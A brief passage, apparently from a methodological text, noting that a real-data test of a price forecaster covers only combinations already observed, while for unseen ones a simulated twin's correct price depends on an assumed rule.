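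The real-data half of this test works only for combinations that have already occurred. For a combination that has never occurred, the twin can show what a forecaster would predict, but the correct price still depends on the assumed rule.
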